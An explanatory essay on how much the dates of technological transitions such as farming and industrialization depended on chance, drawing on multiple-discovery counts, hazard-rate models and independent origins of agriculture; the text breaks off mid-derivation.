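# How contingent was the timing of past technological transitions?

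## What it means for the date of a transition to be contingent

A technological transition is a change in technology large enough to alter how most people in a society live, or how fast its economy grows. Farming, printing and industrialization are the usual examples. Historians, economists and philosophers disagree about how much the dates of these changes depended on accident. They disagree, for example, about whether farming could have come thousands of years later than it did, or whether Britain could have industrialized in 1600. The answer also matters for predicting when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

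History has run only once, so the date of a transition can't show how much its timing could have varied, just as one throw can't show whether a die is loaded. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. One would expect that date if such an engine was bound to appear at about that time, but it could also have occurred if the engine was a fluke that might as easily have come in 1600 or 1950. The writer Kevin Kelly, who thinks the broad course of technology is inevitable, concedes in *Progression of the Inevitable* that nobody will have indisputable proof without a time machine.

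Arguments about inevitability also tend to confuse whether a technology would have come at all with whether it could have come at another time, in another place, from another inventor or in another form. Timing contingency concerns only the time. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree*, an essay about a timeline of more than 1,550 technologies, dates the light bulb to 1879, when Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan made the first practical versions. Without Edison, someone else would have got the credit, but the date might hardly have changed. Writing had three or four independent origins, so no one place was essential to it, but that doesn't settle whether it could have come two thousand years sooner. The economist Matt Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, suspects that the major kinds of technology will tend to appear eventually in any society that keeps improving its tools, but that their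 timing, sequence and details could differ a good deal. If he is right, the arrival of a major kind of technology can fairly be called inevitable even though its date is contingent.

### Replaying the tape

The idea of settling such questions by rerunning history comes from biology. In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked readers to imagine rewinding the tape of life, erasing everything that followed, and letting it run again. He expected every replay to take a radically different path and doubted that humans would evolve again. Gould cared mostly about which creatures would appear, but the same thought experiment works for dates.

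Stephen Jay Gould's *Wonderful Life* is unclear about what replaying the tape of life involves. The philosopher John Beatty, in *Replaying Life's Tape*, finds two versions in the book. In one, the tape restarts from an identical point, and any difference in outcome is due to chance. In the other, someone alters a small early event and the consequences grow. Beatty prefers the identical version because the altered one doesn't explain where the alteration came from and leaves open whether the original event was itself a matter of chance. The same objection applies to technology. Asking what would have happened if Watt had died young is an altered replay, and it leaves out how likely an early death was. Repeating an identical replay many times would give a range of dates and their probabilities.

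Biologists have since run replays of this kind on a small scale. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews 51 such studies. The best known began in 1988, when researchers founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone. The growth medium contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot live on when oxygen is present. One population evolved the ability to do so after more than 31,000 generations, but the other eleven still had not after 65,000.

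The researchers had frozen samples every 500 generations, so they could restart the successful population from 16 points in its past, and they reran it thousands of times. The ability to use citrate evolved again only in reruns that began from generation 20,000 or later, which implies that some enabling mutation had arisen by then. The population was therefore more likely to evolve citrate use from generation 25,000 than from generation 5,000.

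Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, doubt the lesson about contingency and treat it as an impression created by the lack of a second success. Blount and colleagues themselves report that other researchers obtained new citrate-using mutants, though only through long and intense selection. The wait evidently depends on the experimenter's conditions as well as on luck, so a claim about contingency has to specify what stays the same in every rerun.

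### Starting points and spread

Timing contingency is how widely the date of a technological transition would vary if history were rerun many times from the same starting point, with everything before that point unchanged. The date is robust if the transition would happen within the same few decades in nearly all the reruns, and highly contingent if its date would vary by millennia.

Whether a spread in years is large depends on the starting point. Suppose that industrialization arrives in 1800 on average across all the reruns, and that the standard deviation of its arrival dates (roughly, their typical distance from the average) is 500 years. That is small compared with the average wait of about 11,800 years from 10,000 BCE, but it is five times the average wait of 100 years from 1700. To produce a spread that large from 1700, something like 99 in 100 reruns would have to industrialize after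 50 years and the other one after 5,000.

Relative spread puts this into one number. It is the standard deviation of the arrival date divided by the average wait from the starting point:

relative spread = standard deviation of arrival date ÷ average wait

In the example it is 500 ÷ 11,800, or about 0.04, from 10,000 BCE, and 500 ÷ 100, or 5, from 1700.

In practice, the spread in years would shrink as the starting point moved later, since less would remain to go differently, but the relative spread (the standard deviation divided by the average wait) can still rise. Imagine a transition that needs 100 steps, one after another, each with the same chance of success every year and an average wait of 118 years. The standard deviation for each step is then also 118 years. Over the whole chain, short and long waits largely cancel, so the average wait is 11,800 years but the standard deviation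 is only 1,180 years (118 times the square root of 100), giving a relative spread of 0.1. When only the last step remains, the average wait and the standard deviation are both 118 years, so the relative spread is 1.

In real history, steps overlap, and a long war or a change of climate can delay many of them together. The delays then no longer cancel out, and the spread of possible dates from an early starting point is wider than the sum gives.

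### Contingency and predictability

Writers often treat "contingent" as another word for "unpredictable". *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences* quotes Ben-Menahem's 1997 complaint about conflating contingency with chance, and Blount and colleagues find that Gould mixed two senses of the word, dependence on something else and accident. Distinguishing contingency from unpredictability matters for dates because how much a date would vary across reruns of history is a property of that history, while its predictability depends on what a forecaster knows.

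A date can be robust and still be hard to predict, usually because the technology depends on a missing prerequisite, such as a piece of knowledge, a material, a tool or a condition. According to Asterisk, weather forecasting was impossible before the telegraph because messages travelled too slowly to stay ahead of the weather. Suppose the telegraph would have arrived within a decade or two of its actual date in almost every rerun, and forecasting soon after. The date of forecasting would then be robust too. But someone studying clouds and barometers in 1780 would have had little reason to guess that forecasting required faster messages, and so no good way to predict when it would begin. The bacteria are a clearer case, since nobody watching the flasks at generation 20,000 could have seen that one population had acquired the prerequisite.

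Prerequisites set the earliest possible date, but the actual date can be much later. Glassmakers in the Middle East were blowing glass about 2,000 years ago. An hourglass needs blown glass, but the earliest evidence of one is an Italian painting of 1338, a few decades after the first fully mechanical clocks in Europe. We can't tell from this gap alone whether the hourglass could have come a thousand years sooner, or whether it also required people who wanted one or some further prerequisite that nobody has listed.

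Contingent dates are also often easy to predict shortly beforehand. Once builders had laid most of the track of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, an observer could have forecast the opening to within months, even if the decision to build had depended on a string of accidents in finance and politics. Whether people predicted a transition shortly beforehand or were surprised by it is therefore weak evidence about how contingent its date was.

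### One transition, several dates

Even a small device may not have a single date of invention. The light-emitting diode has at least three candidates in Asterisk's account: 1927, when Oleg Losev made a working version in the Soviet Union; 1962, when Texas Instruments and General Electric reinvented it; and 1968, when Hewlett-Packard produced the first practical displays.

A transition has at least three dates: when a technique first worked, when it was widely adopted, and when it had a visible effect on the economy. For maize, these dates are thousands of years apart. *Nutritional adaptations to early maize cultivation* (Neff, Busquets-Vass and colleagues, 2026) reports that domestication was under way in southwestern Mexico by about 9,000 years ago, that cultivation was established in the wider region by about 7,500 years ago, and that maize was the dietary staple by 4,000 years ago. *Multi-isotope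 analysis of mammal bones provides environmental context* (Somerville, Casar and colleagues, 2026) reports that maize farming became widespread across the Americas between about 4,500 and 3,500 years ago. Such gaps are not unique to maize. *Human-Plant Coevolution*, a modelling study of the origins of farming, describes archaeological evidence that people could cultivate wild plants for thousands of years before domestic traits began to take hold, and that those traits could take thousands more to become established.

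Steam went faster, but it still took decades. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2003) starts from Watt's patent of 1769, when Newcomen's older engines were already in use. Steam matched water as a source of power in Britain only in 1830, and its greatest contribution to productivity growth came in the third quarter of the nineteenth century. The paper puts the lag at about 80 years, against about 40 for electricity in the United States, and the journal version (Crafts 2004) places the peak about a hundred years after Watt. Much of the delay came from the early engines, which ran at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. Water therefore stayed competitive for many purposes until better boilers made high pressure economical. Faster or slower progress in boilermaking could have shifted steam's economic impact by decades without changing the date of Watt's patent.

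The last of these dates is also the hardest to pin down. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate that productivity in England did not grow between 1250 and 1590, grew by about 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and then grew by about 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. On that evidence, growth began in 1600. They contrast this with a traditional view that puts the start around 1800, a rival account in which Western Europe pulled away from about 1500, and estimates of British income per person that rise slowly from 1270 on. These dates span five centuries, but all describe the same history. The spread reflects disagreement about what to measure and how well the records measure it, and it can easily be mistaken for contingency. Similarly, comparing the first domesticated maize in Mexico with the first villages living mainly on crops somewhere else would give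 a gap of millennia, largely because the two dates mark different stages.

### Substitutes for a rerun

Since nobody can restart a society from 10,000 BCE, the evidence on timing comes from four substitutes.

Societies that developed without contact with one another are the closest thing to natural reruns of history. There are only a handful of them, and they started with different plants, animals and land, so a gap between their transition dates reflects both luck and these differences. In *No True Scotland*, the blogger criticalmaas anticipates that a determinist can also object that such societies were never "true" technological civilizations, and that their histories tell us little about modern technology.

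Multiples are inventions or discoveries that two or more people or teams made independently. When a second team was a year behind the first, losing the first would probably have delayed the result by about a year. But the rivals usually shared the same books and prerequisites. Their near-ties are therefore evidence that one inventor mattered little to the date, but much weaker evidence about whether those shared conditions could have come together a century later.

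Historians can also reason through what would have followed had some event gone differently. The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2001) used this approach in *King Kong and Cold Fusion* to examine contingency in the history of technology. He presented the paper at a conference on counterfactual history, part of a project by Tetlock, Lebow and Parker that used the rise of the West as a deliberately hard test case. The answers people reach this way tend to depend on the theories they hold. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow 2001) found that professional observers of world politics who were strongly committed to a general law of history and preferred closed explanations were more likely to reject scenarios in which a familiar outcome nearly failed to happen.

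Simulations match the definition of timing contingency most closely. A modeller runs a model of economic growth many times from the same starting point, with random shocks, and records how much the date of the transition varies. The spread of dates depends heavily on the size and duration of the shocks, which the modeller sets and can estimate only from the one history that happened.

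## How often inventions are made twice, and what that says about delay

Multiples are easier to collect than the other substitutes for rerunning history, and scholars have collected them for more than a century. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150. The usual examples are calculus (Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz), evolution by natural selection (Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace) and the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell filed a patent in 1876 hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) reports that the sociologist Robert Merton had 264 cases by 1961. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later spent a decade assembling the largest list, of 1,434.

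People usually read these lists as evidence that discoveries become nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are paying attention to the problem. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, points out that several people had reached this idea independently, including Macaulay, Engels and Einstein. Merton took it further than most. As the historian John Hedley Brooke explained in the London Review of Books, Merton held that multiples (discoveries made independently by more than one person) are the rule, and that singletons (discoveries with only one known maker) would have been multiples if the first discovery had not forestalled the others. On this view, Darwin's rivals would have made the same discovery, but stopped because he had published.

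This is hard to refute, since anyone can describe a singleton as a discovery that others were pursuing until someone beat them to it. But Merton qualified the word "inevitable", writing that it applies only under conditions that nobody had properly identified. Historians know who solved a problem, but usually not how many others tried and failed. Without that, they can't say how many scientists, and how good, it takes to make a solution likely within a given number of years, which they would need to know to support a claim about dates.

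The lists also mix near-ties with rediscoveries that came generations apart. *Re-inventing Willis* tabulates some from mathematics. Bienaymé and Cournot described the branching process, a model of how family lines multiply or die out, in 1845–47. Galton and Watson found it again in 1873–75, and Fisher in 1922. Yule published a related process in 1925, Fermi arrived at it in 1949, and Huberman and Adamic in 1999. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, was also derived repeatedly. These all count as multiples, but they hardly suggest that losing the first discoverer would have delayed the discovery by only a few hours or a year.

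A more basic limitation is that the lists don't include the total number of discoveries. Ogburn and Thomas could have found their 150 cases among 300 discoveries or among 3 million. They looked for duplicates, so their list can show that duplication happens but not how often.

### Measuring the rate

Estimating how often discoveries are duplicated requires a set of discoveries chosen without regard to whether anyone duplicated them. *How common is independent discovery?* (Clancy) reviews several studies that come close to this. In the oldest, a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics by the sociologist Hagstrom, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers. 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project, which implies a chance of about 2.5% per project if they were on average halfway through.

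Hill and Stein found almost the same figure with much better data. They studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and usually have to deposit each finished model in a shared database before they can publish. The deposits stay confidential until publication, so they can be used to identify teams that solved closely related proteins without seeing one another's results. Hill and Stein found that 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discovery between 1999 and 2017. Their data are about as close as anyone has come to a census of the ideas in a field, but structural biology has well-defined problems, which makes duplicates easy to recognize.

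Other methods give a wide range of estimates. Painter and colleagues found that 197 of 3,488 new technical words in evolutionary medicine (5.6%) were introduced by more than one paper in the same year. That count includes cases where the same authors used their new word in two papers, and Clancy thinks 2 to 3% is more plausible. Bikard searched a medical literature database of 29.3 million papers for pairs that other scientists habitually cite together, and found 10,927. Dividing that by the total number of papers would understate the rate, because only papers with enough citations and accessible text could qualify.

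The figure for patents is lower still. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, not the first to apply, and the patent office held a proceeding called an interference when two applicants claimed the same invention. Clancy compares the 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014 with about 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same period and gets 0.02%, even counting every interference as a true duplicate. But patents are a poor measure of how often inventions are duplicated. Bikard notes in INSEAD Knowledge that scientists can share credit for a discovery, whereas inventors generally can't. Someone who learns that a rival has already patented the idea has little reason to file.

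Brian Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, an essay on his site Construction Physics, gets a very different answer. He took about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and searched for rivals to each. He counted as a rival any description of a mechanism that could plausibly have worked, any serious attempt to build the invention, and any success or near-success. Of the 190 inventions, 105 (55%) had a rival and 72 (38%) had more than one success or near-success. The shares varied little between electrical, chemical, mechanical and other inventions and showed no clear trend over time, although the share with multiple successes may have fallen somewhat in the twentieth century.

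Some of the gap between 2.9% and 55% comes from how long a period the researchers considered. Hill and Stein count teams whose work overlapped before publication. Potter counts Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent for a device like the transistor as a rival to the one Bell Labs tried to patent in 1948. If a second attempt has a 3% chance of turning up each year, the chance that at least one turns up within 26 years is 55%. Potter's total could, in principle, come from a yearly rate no higher than the one in structural biology. However, many of his cases are much closer together in time. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle both first ran experimental jet engines in 1937, and two independent inventions of the electron microscope date from 1931 and 1932.

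### Why important inventions have more rivals

The rest of the gap probably reflects the importance of the problems, since more people work on a problem that is widely seen as worth solving. If each team has a 0.5% chance of solving a problem in a given year, five teams together have a chance of about 2.5%, and twenty have a chance of about 9.5%.

Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would receive, using only information available before scientists started work, and found that more promising proteins drew more teams. The most popular cluster of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median cluster. Papers on proteins that more than one team discovered received 26 citations in five years, against 17 for the rest. Clancy finds weaker signs of the same pattern elsewhere. In Hagstrom's survey, scientists with more citations were more likely to report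 that someone had beaten them to a discovery, and more valuable US patents more often block a later application for lack of novelty.

He concludes that the main trunk of science and technology is fairly robust but its branches and twigs are not. The exceptions on the trunk would be ideas that few people were looking for because their importance became clear only afterwards. Accidental inventions are also exceptions. Lemley says in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that almost all significant technologies had two or more near-simultaneous inventors, and that the few with only one often came from an accident or an experimental error. When nobody was trying to make a thing, the person who stumbled on it had no rivals close to inventing it.

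Potter is less worried about overlooked ideas. His sample includes discoveries whose importance people recognized only later, such as electrical induction, and its rate of multiples is still high. But he admits that this is weak evidence, because he did not separate the inventions people were seeking from those they came to value in hindsight. A high average could easily hide a minority of inventions that are likely to be overlooked, and a transition that depends on one of them can be delayed for a long time.

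### From rates to delays

A rate of duplication matters to timing because it indicates how soon someone else would have done the work. The useful quantity is the hazard rate, the chance per year that something not yet invented gets invented. If the hazard rate is h and stays constant, the chance that nobody has made the invention after T years is

(1 − h)^T

and the average wait is 1/h years.

Clancy applies this to the scientific studies. Suppose a project takes a year and carries a 2 to 3% risk that someone else will finish first. If the original team drops the idea and the yearly risk stays the same, there is a 54 to 67% chance that nobody will have published it 20 years later. If the project takes two years, the yearly risk is about half as large and the chance rises to 74 to 82%. The table adds other rates.

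| Hazard rate per year | Still unmade after 20 years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 1,000 years |
| 0.8% | 85% | 125 years |
| 2% | 67% | 50 years |
| 3% | 54% | 33 years |
| 10% | 12% | 10 years |

The 0.8% row comes from Clancy's estimate that at most 8% of patented inventions are independently reinvented within a decade. He puts little weight on the figure, since some of the "reinventors" may have been copying and others may have searched the records and given up. The 10% row is his supposition about important ideas. Every row applies only if the invention's prerequisites exist. Lilienfeld almost certainly could not have built a working transistor with the materials of 1926, so the hazard rate then was effectively zero, however many people had the idea.

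The rate also doesn't have to stay constant. It may rise as the surrounding knowledge fills in, or fall as researchers move on to other subjects. But the arithmetic does show that waits of several decades need no special explanation. In another essay, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, Potter writes that the scientific and technological ingredients of the maser, the microwave forerunner of the laser, were in place for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of combining them. At a hazard rate of 2 or 3%, that would be an ordinary delay.

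A better test would be to hide discoveries from half the world and see how long the other half takes to make them. Wars have occasionally created similar conditions. During the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85%. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared the titles of papers from the two sides and found that they grew less alike with every year of the war. Scientists who could no longer read each other's work drifted towards different subjects. On the strong version of Merton's view, one might have expected them to keep making the same discoveries in parallel.

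The Cold War separated Soviet and American researchers for longer. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might help, before a Soviet mathematician showed him that Soviet colleagues had done a lot of work on such problems. Yet Borjas and Doran found little change in the number of American mathematics papers, or in how often others cited them, after the Soviet collapse. Clancy notes that at a hazard rate of 2 to 3%, full isolation should have left most Soviet ideas unknown in America. The important ones may have leaked across the border, or Americans may have already found them independently. Clancy suggests checking how many of the 100 most cited Soviet papers that stayed within the country had American counterparts, which would do much to settle the question.

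### The inventions that nobody made

Multiples can be common even when no particular invention is inevitable. Imagine 1,000 equally attractive problems and 1,000 teams, each of which picks one problem at random and solves it. On average, 368 problems go unsolved, 368 are solved by one team, and 264 are solved by two or more, so about 42% of the solved problems are multiples.

This is roughly the Poisson model, which the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed as an explanation of the lists. If each potential discovery has λ discoverers on average, and they arrive independently, the chance that it has exactly k of them is

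λ^k · e^(−λ) / k!

and the chance that it has none is e^(−λ). Nobody can count the discoveries with no discoverer, but the visible part of the distribution (how many have one, two, three and so on) allows an estimate of λ and hence of the missing part.

Simonton's *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of summaries of his own papers, describes two tests on multiples, which are discoveries or inventions made independently by more than one person. In 1978 he found that the Poisson distribution accounts for almost all the variation in the counts collected by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. The distribution also implies that a large proportion of possible discoveries were never made, and he concluded that scientific and technical advance is largely indeterminate. In 1979 he used 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors to compare three explanations of multiples (genius, the spirit of the age,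 and chance). Chance did best, followed by the spirit of the age.

Potter's sample makes it possible to put rough numbers on the failures. The following is only an illustration, which Potter does not give himself. His list leaves out inventions that nobody made, so the right model is a Poisson distribution without its zero class. In that model, the share of inventions with more than one maker is

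1 − λ / (e^λ − 1)

If this is 55%, his share of inventions with any kind of rival, then λ is about 1.4 and e^(−λ) is 24%. If it is 38%, his share with more than one success or near-success, then λ is about 0.9 and e^(−λ) is 41%. So even among inventions this prominent, between about a quarter and two-fifths of those that were possible would have gone unmade in the same window of time.

Most of the inventions missed in one window would be made later. If conditions stayed the same, a second window of equal length would reduce the unmade share to between 6 and 17%. Potter's rivals are sometimes a year apart and sometimes decades apart, so the window has no definite length. If it were 20 years, the two means would correspond to hazard rates of about 7% and 4% a year, between the rates for ordinary papers and the rate Clancy supposes for important ones.

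Li and colleagues reject the Poisson model. They re-examined Merton's and Simonton's lists, protein data and a large set of influential papers, and found that all four have a long tail, with more cases of many discoverers than independent chance would produce. To find multiples among the papers, they used the disruption index, which measures whether later authors cite a paper instead of the work it built on. They treated papers that had displaced the same earlier work as versions of one breakthrough. But according to *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), a single missing citation can swing the index from one extreme to the other, and the index can hide a simultaneous discovery when one discoverer cites another. The tail is probably real, though, because it also appears in the three datasets that don't rely on the index.

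Li and colleagues think their results support Merton anyway, because breakthroughs come in multiples. That conclusion doesn't extend to breakthroughs that nobody made. A long tail suggests that some problems attract many people and others almost nobody, and this inequality raises the number of inventions that nobody makes for a given share of multiples. For instance, if the average number of discoverers varies across inventions according to an exponential distribution, the missing share that fits Potter's figures is 45 to 62%, compared with 24 to 41% when all inventions are alike. Li and colleagues do allow that funding, infrastructure and collaboration affect how and when breakthroughs happen, so they claim much less about timing than their title might suggest.

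### From one invention to a transition

The delays to the many inventions behind a transition partly cancel out, as in the imagined chain of 100 steps. In general, suppose that N steps follow one another, each with an exponentially distributed wait, the kind that a constant hazard rate produces, whose average and standard deviation are both m years. The averages add up to N·m. For independent waits the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) also add up, which gives N·m² and a standard deviation of m·√N. Therefore

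relative spread = m·√N ÷ (N·m) = 1/√N

Ten successive steps, each with a hazard rate of 10% a year, take 100 years on average, with a standard deviation of 32 years. Removing the inventor of one step at the moment of success would add ten years on average, a tenth of the expected total. At a hazard rate of 2.5%, the same ten steps would take 400 years on average, with a standard deviation of 126 years. The relative spread is the same, but a difference of 126 years would matter much more to the people living through it.

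The cancelling is weaker when one step is much harder than the others. Nine steps averaging 5 years each and one averaging 55 also add up to 100 years, but the standard deviation is then 57 years, because nearly all the variation comes from the hard step. If people instead work on ten prerequisites at once, and each takes ten years on average, the last one arrives after about 29 years, with a standard deviation of about 12. The wait is much shorter, but the standard deviation is a larger fraction of the average, 0.42 compared with 0.32 for the same steps in series.

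Common shocks, such as wars or changes of climate that affect many inventions at once, do more damage to the calculation. A simple way to include them is to multiply every wait in a given rerun by the same random factor, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of c. The relative spread then becomes

√(c² + (1 + c²)/N)

When c is 0.3, the ten steps take 100 years, plus or minus 45. Dividing the same century into 100 one-year steps reduces the spread to 32 years, and adding more steps can't bring it below 30. Without common shocks, the spread for 100 steps would be 10 years. A long chain of well-contested inventions therefore gives a narrow range of dates only if no shock affects the whole chain.

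Many historical shocks could have changed when inventions were made. Simonton compared scientific and technical activity with warfare in Europe for each year from 1500 to 1903, and found less activity during defensive and balance-of-power wars within Europe, though not during civil or imperial ones. Effects on the next generation were less consistent. In an earlier study of seven countries, he found that war seemed to encourage later science in England and Russia and discourage it in Spain, with no significant relationship in Germany or Italy. A shock widens the range of possible dates for an invention even when its direction is unpredictable. Mokyr gives the First World War as an example of an accident with general effects, since the European economies had been on a steady course and took three decades or more to return to it.

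A very gifted person can also be a common shock to the timing of many discoveries. Merton argued that a scientific genius is someone whose discoveries would all have been made eventually, but by a considerable number of other people. If so, a genius's early death would delay many discoveries, even though someone else could have made each one.

### Famous cases and doubtful duplicates

Potter's list contains only inventions that somebody eventually made and that became famous. Historians have studied these in detail, often because the inventors sued each other, so the rivals are on record. Potter would like to see the same exercise for obscure inventions but expects it to be difficult, because hardly anyone wrote about them. This bias toward famous inventions is less serious for dating transitions, which depend disproportionately on important inventions. The absence of failures is a worse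 problem. The list omits useful devices that nobody ever thought of, and if a device went unthought of for 300 years before somebody invented it, the list shows only the date of invention and not the delay.

Independence is also hard to establish. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways of vulcanizing rubber, but Hancock apparently started by working backwards from a sample of Goodyear's rubber. Li and colleagues treat Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's discovery of the double helix as independent of James Watson and Francis Crick's, although Watson and Crick used Franklin's X-ray data. Edison's accusers say he stole Louis Le Prince's work for his early motion picture camera, but Potter could not tell whether this was true.

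Potter tried to exclude purely derivative work but generally trusted historians who called two efforts independent. If he was wrong about half of the 72 inventions with more than one success or near-success, that would still leave 36 out of 190, or 19%, more than six times the rate for protein structures. Some cases are beyond reasonable doubt. Lilienfeld's patent, for example, came to light only when Bell Labs tried to file its own. Simonton also thought that the lists might greatly undercount multiples, especially those with only two or three discoverers. Mistakes about independence probably make the estimated rate for major inventions too high, but the true rate is still far above the rate for ordinary papers.

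### What the rivals had in common

Mokyr raises a more serious difficulty. Rival inventors shared the knowledge that made their invention likely. He thinks the better question is whether the light bulb would have been invented if the Western world had never discovered electricity, rather than whether it would have been invented without Edison. Similarly, once Europeans had the ships and navigation of the late fifteenth century, somebody was going to reach America sooner or later, even without Columbus. The voyage would have been much less likely with the seafaring of the ancient Greeks.

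Mokyr separates three levels at which the history of technology could have gone differently. The lowest is useful knowledge, meaning any awareness of how nature behaves, from physics to the properties of materials and the habits of animals, which people may or may not acquire. The next is the conversion of knowledge into techniques, or instructions for making and doing things, which doesn't happen automatically. Mokyr says earlier societies could have developed wheelbarrows and spectacles, both medieval inventions, and barbed wire and anaesthesia, both from the nineteenth century, but nobody had thought of them. The highest level is selection, where people choose which of the available techniques to use. Prejudice, vested interests or a poor guess about the benefits can keep a workable technique out of use, and Mokyr doubts that the electric car and the airship lost simply because they were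 inferior.

Counts of multiples bear mainly on the middle level, the conversion of existing knowledge into an invention. Seven men in four countries independently discovered stainless steel, which shows that someone was close to certain to turn the metallurgical knowledge of the time into a steel that doesn't rust. It shows much less about why that knowledge existed in that century and not two centuries earlier or later. Merton would probably have agreed, since he took multiples as proof that distant scientists were responding to much the same social and intellectual forces. The rates also leave out selection, since five people can invent the same thing and it can still take 50 years to find customers.

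Many of the discoveries that make up useful knowledge were also multiples, so one can argue that the hazard-rate calculation applies to every layer of knowledge, with each layer likely given the one beneath it. But nearly all the layers come from one connected community of scholars and inventors, mostly in Europe and later North America, and anything that had delayed this community would have delayed every layer at once. In the terms used above, the layers form a single chain with a large common shock. Mokyr doubts that the knowledge behind antibiotics or nuclear reactors would ever have appeared without the West, though this judgement depends on his explanation of European growth. The most direct check is to compare when societies that did not share such knowledge made the same large change.

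## Agriculture and what followed it on separate continents

Farming is the best case for that comparison because people in many parts of the world took it up without learning it from one another. Larson, Piperno and colleagues (2014), in *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies*, count at least 11 regions where people independently domesticated plants or animals. The dates fall into two periods, about 12,000 to 9,000 years ago and about 7,000 to 4,000 years ago.

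The main evidence that farming began independently in different places is the crops. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, point out that the well-understood centres each had their own early crops and apparently had no farming neighbours when they started. For example, people in eastern North America grew sunflower, goosefoot, marsh elder and a local squash long before Mexican maize reached them. Other cases are less certain, and Larson and colleagues warn that the evidence is often not enough to tell whether people started farming independently or got the idea from farmers elsewhere.

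The table gives rough dates for ten candidates. The dates for Southwest Asia and eastern North America come from Matranga's *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (2024), an economist's study of why farming began where it did. The date for rice comes from a review, *Unravelling domestication* (2025), and the date for Mexican squash comes from *Future-Proofing Agriculture*. The dates for New Guinea, Africa and India are conventional archaeological estimates.

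| Region | Early crops | Years ago | What the date marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest Asia | wheat, barley | 11,500 | first farmers |
| Mesoamerica | squash, later maize | 10,000 | first squash cultivation |
| Northern South America | squash | 10,000 | first domesticated squash |
| North China | millets | 8,500 | established farming |
| New Guinea | taro, banana, yam | 7,000 | mounded garden beds |
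| Central China | rice | 6,000 | domestic traits evolving |
| Andean highlands | potato, quinoa | 7,000–4,000 | domestication |
| Sudan and the Sahel | sorghum, pearl millet | 5,000 | domestication |
| Eastern North America | squash, sunflower | 4,500 | domestication |
| South India | mungbean, millets | 4,500 | domestication |

The earliest and latest dates are 7,000 years apart, and the standard deviation is about 2,500 years (using 5,500 years ago for the Andes). Our species is at least 200,000 years old, so the gap is less than 4% of our history. But the Holocene, the warm period since the last ice age, began only 11,700 years ago, and the gap is 60% of that. The relative spread is about 0.01 when measured from 200,000 years ago and 0.56 when measured from the start of the Holocene.

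Some of the variation comes from dating different stages. Farmers were well established in northern China by 8,500 years ago, but *Unravelling domestication* reports that millet there had evolved domestic traits only by about 6,500 years ago. Larson and colleagues report that wheat, barley and rice took 2,000 to 4,000 years to stop dropping their seeds when ripe, the usual sign of domestication. For eastern North America, Richerson and colleagues give a date of 6,000 years ago instead of 4,500. Tropical sites also preserve plants badly, so earlier dates may still turn up. Errors of one or two thousand years are therefore likely, but they would not close a gap of 7,000.

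### Why nobody farmed during the last ice age

The relative spread is only 0.01, more plausibly because something held all societies back until about the same time than because they develop on a remarkably regular schedule. Richerson and colleagues think the climate held them back.

Their argument starts from the instability of the ice age climate. Greenland ice cores record abrupt warmings and coolings, often with spikes that lasted only a decade or two. Sediments off California record swings in water temperature of about 8°C between 60,000 and 18,000 years ago, compared with about 2°C in the Holocene. Large areas were also very dry. The air contained about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with 250 at the start of the Holocene, and lower carbon dioxide slows plant growth.

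Farmers suffer more from such a climate than foragers (people who live by hunting and gathering). A forager can switch to whichever plants do well in a given year, but someone who depends on one or two crops can't. Even today, weather destroys perhaps 10% of a country's crops. Richerson and colleagues suggest that floods and droughts that now come once a century might have come once a decade then.

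A way of life based on plants also takes a long time to develop. People have to balance a diet that is low in protein, deal with toxins, and reorganize who does what work and when. In the Zagros foothills of the Near East, one of the fastest cases, the change from light use of plants to settled farming villages took about 4,000 years. During the ice age, the climate changed faster than that, and the local vegetation changed with it, so people would have lost any progress they had made. Richerson and colleagues conclude that farming was impossible under these conditions, though they can't say whether dryness, low carbon dioxide, slow climate swings or fast ones did most to prevent it.

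Richerson and colleagues also argue that farming became compulsory once it was possible, through what they call a competitive ratchet. Farmers get more food from a piece of land, so their numbers grow, and they push out, buy out or convert neighbours who use the land less intensively. Those neighbours can rarely reverse the process.

They also test the main rival theory, that a slow build-up of population eventually forced people to farm. Under the logistic model, in which growth slows as a population approaches the limit its land can support, the time needed to go from a share z₀ of that limit to a larger share z is

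T = (1/r) · ln[ z(1 − z₀) ÷ (z₀(1 − z)) ]

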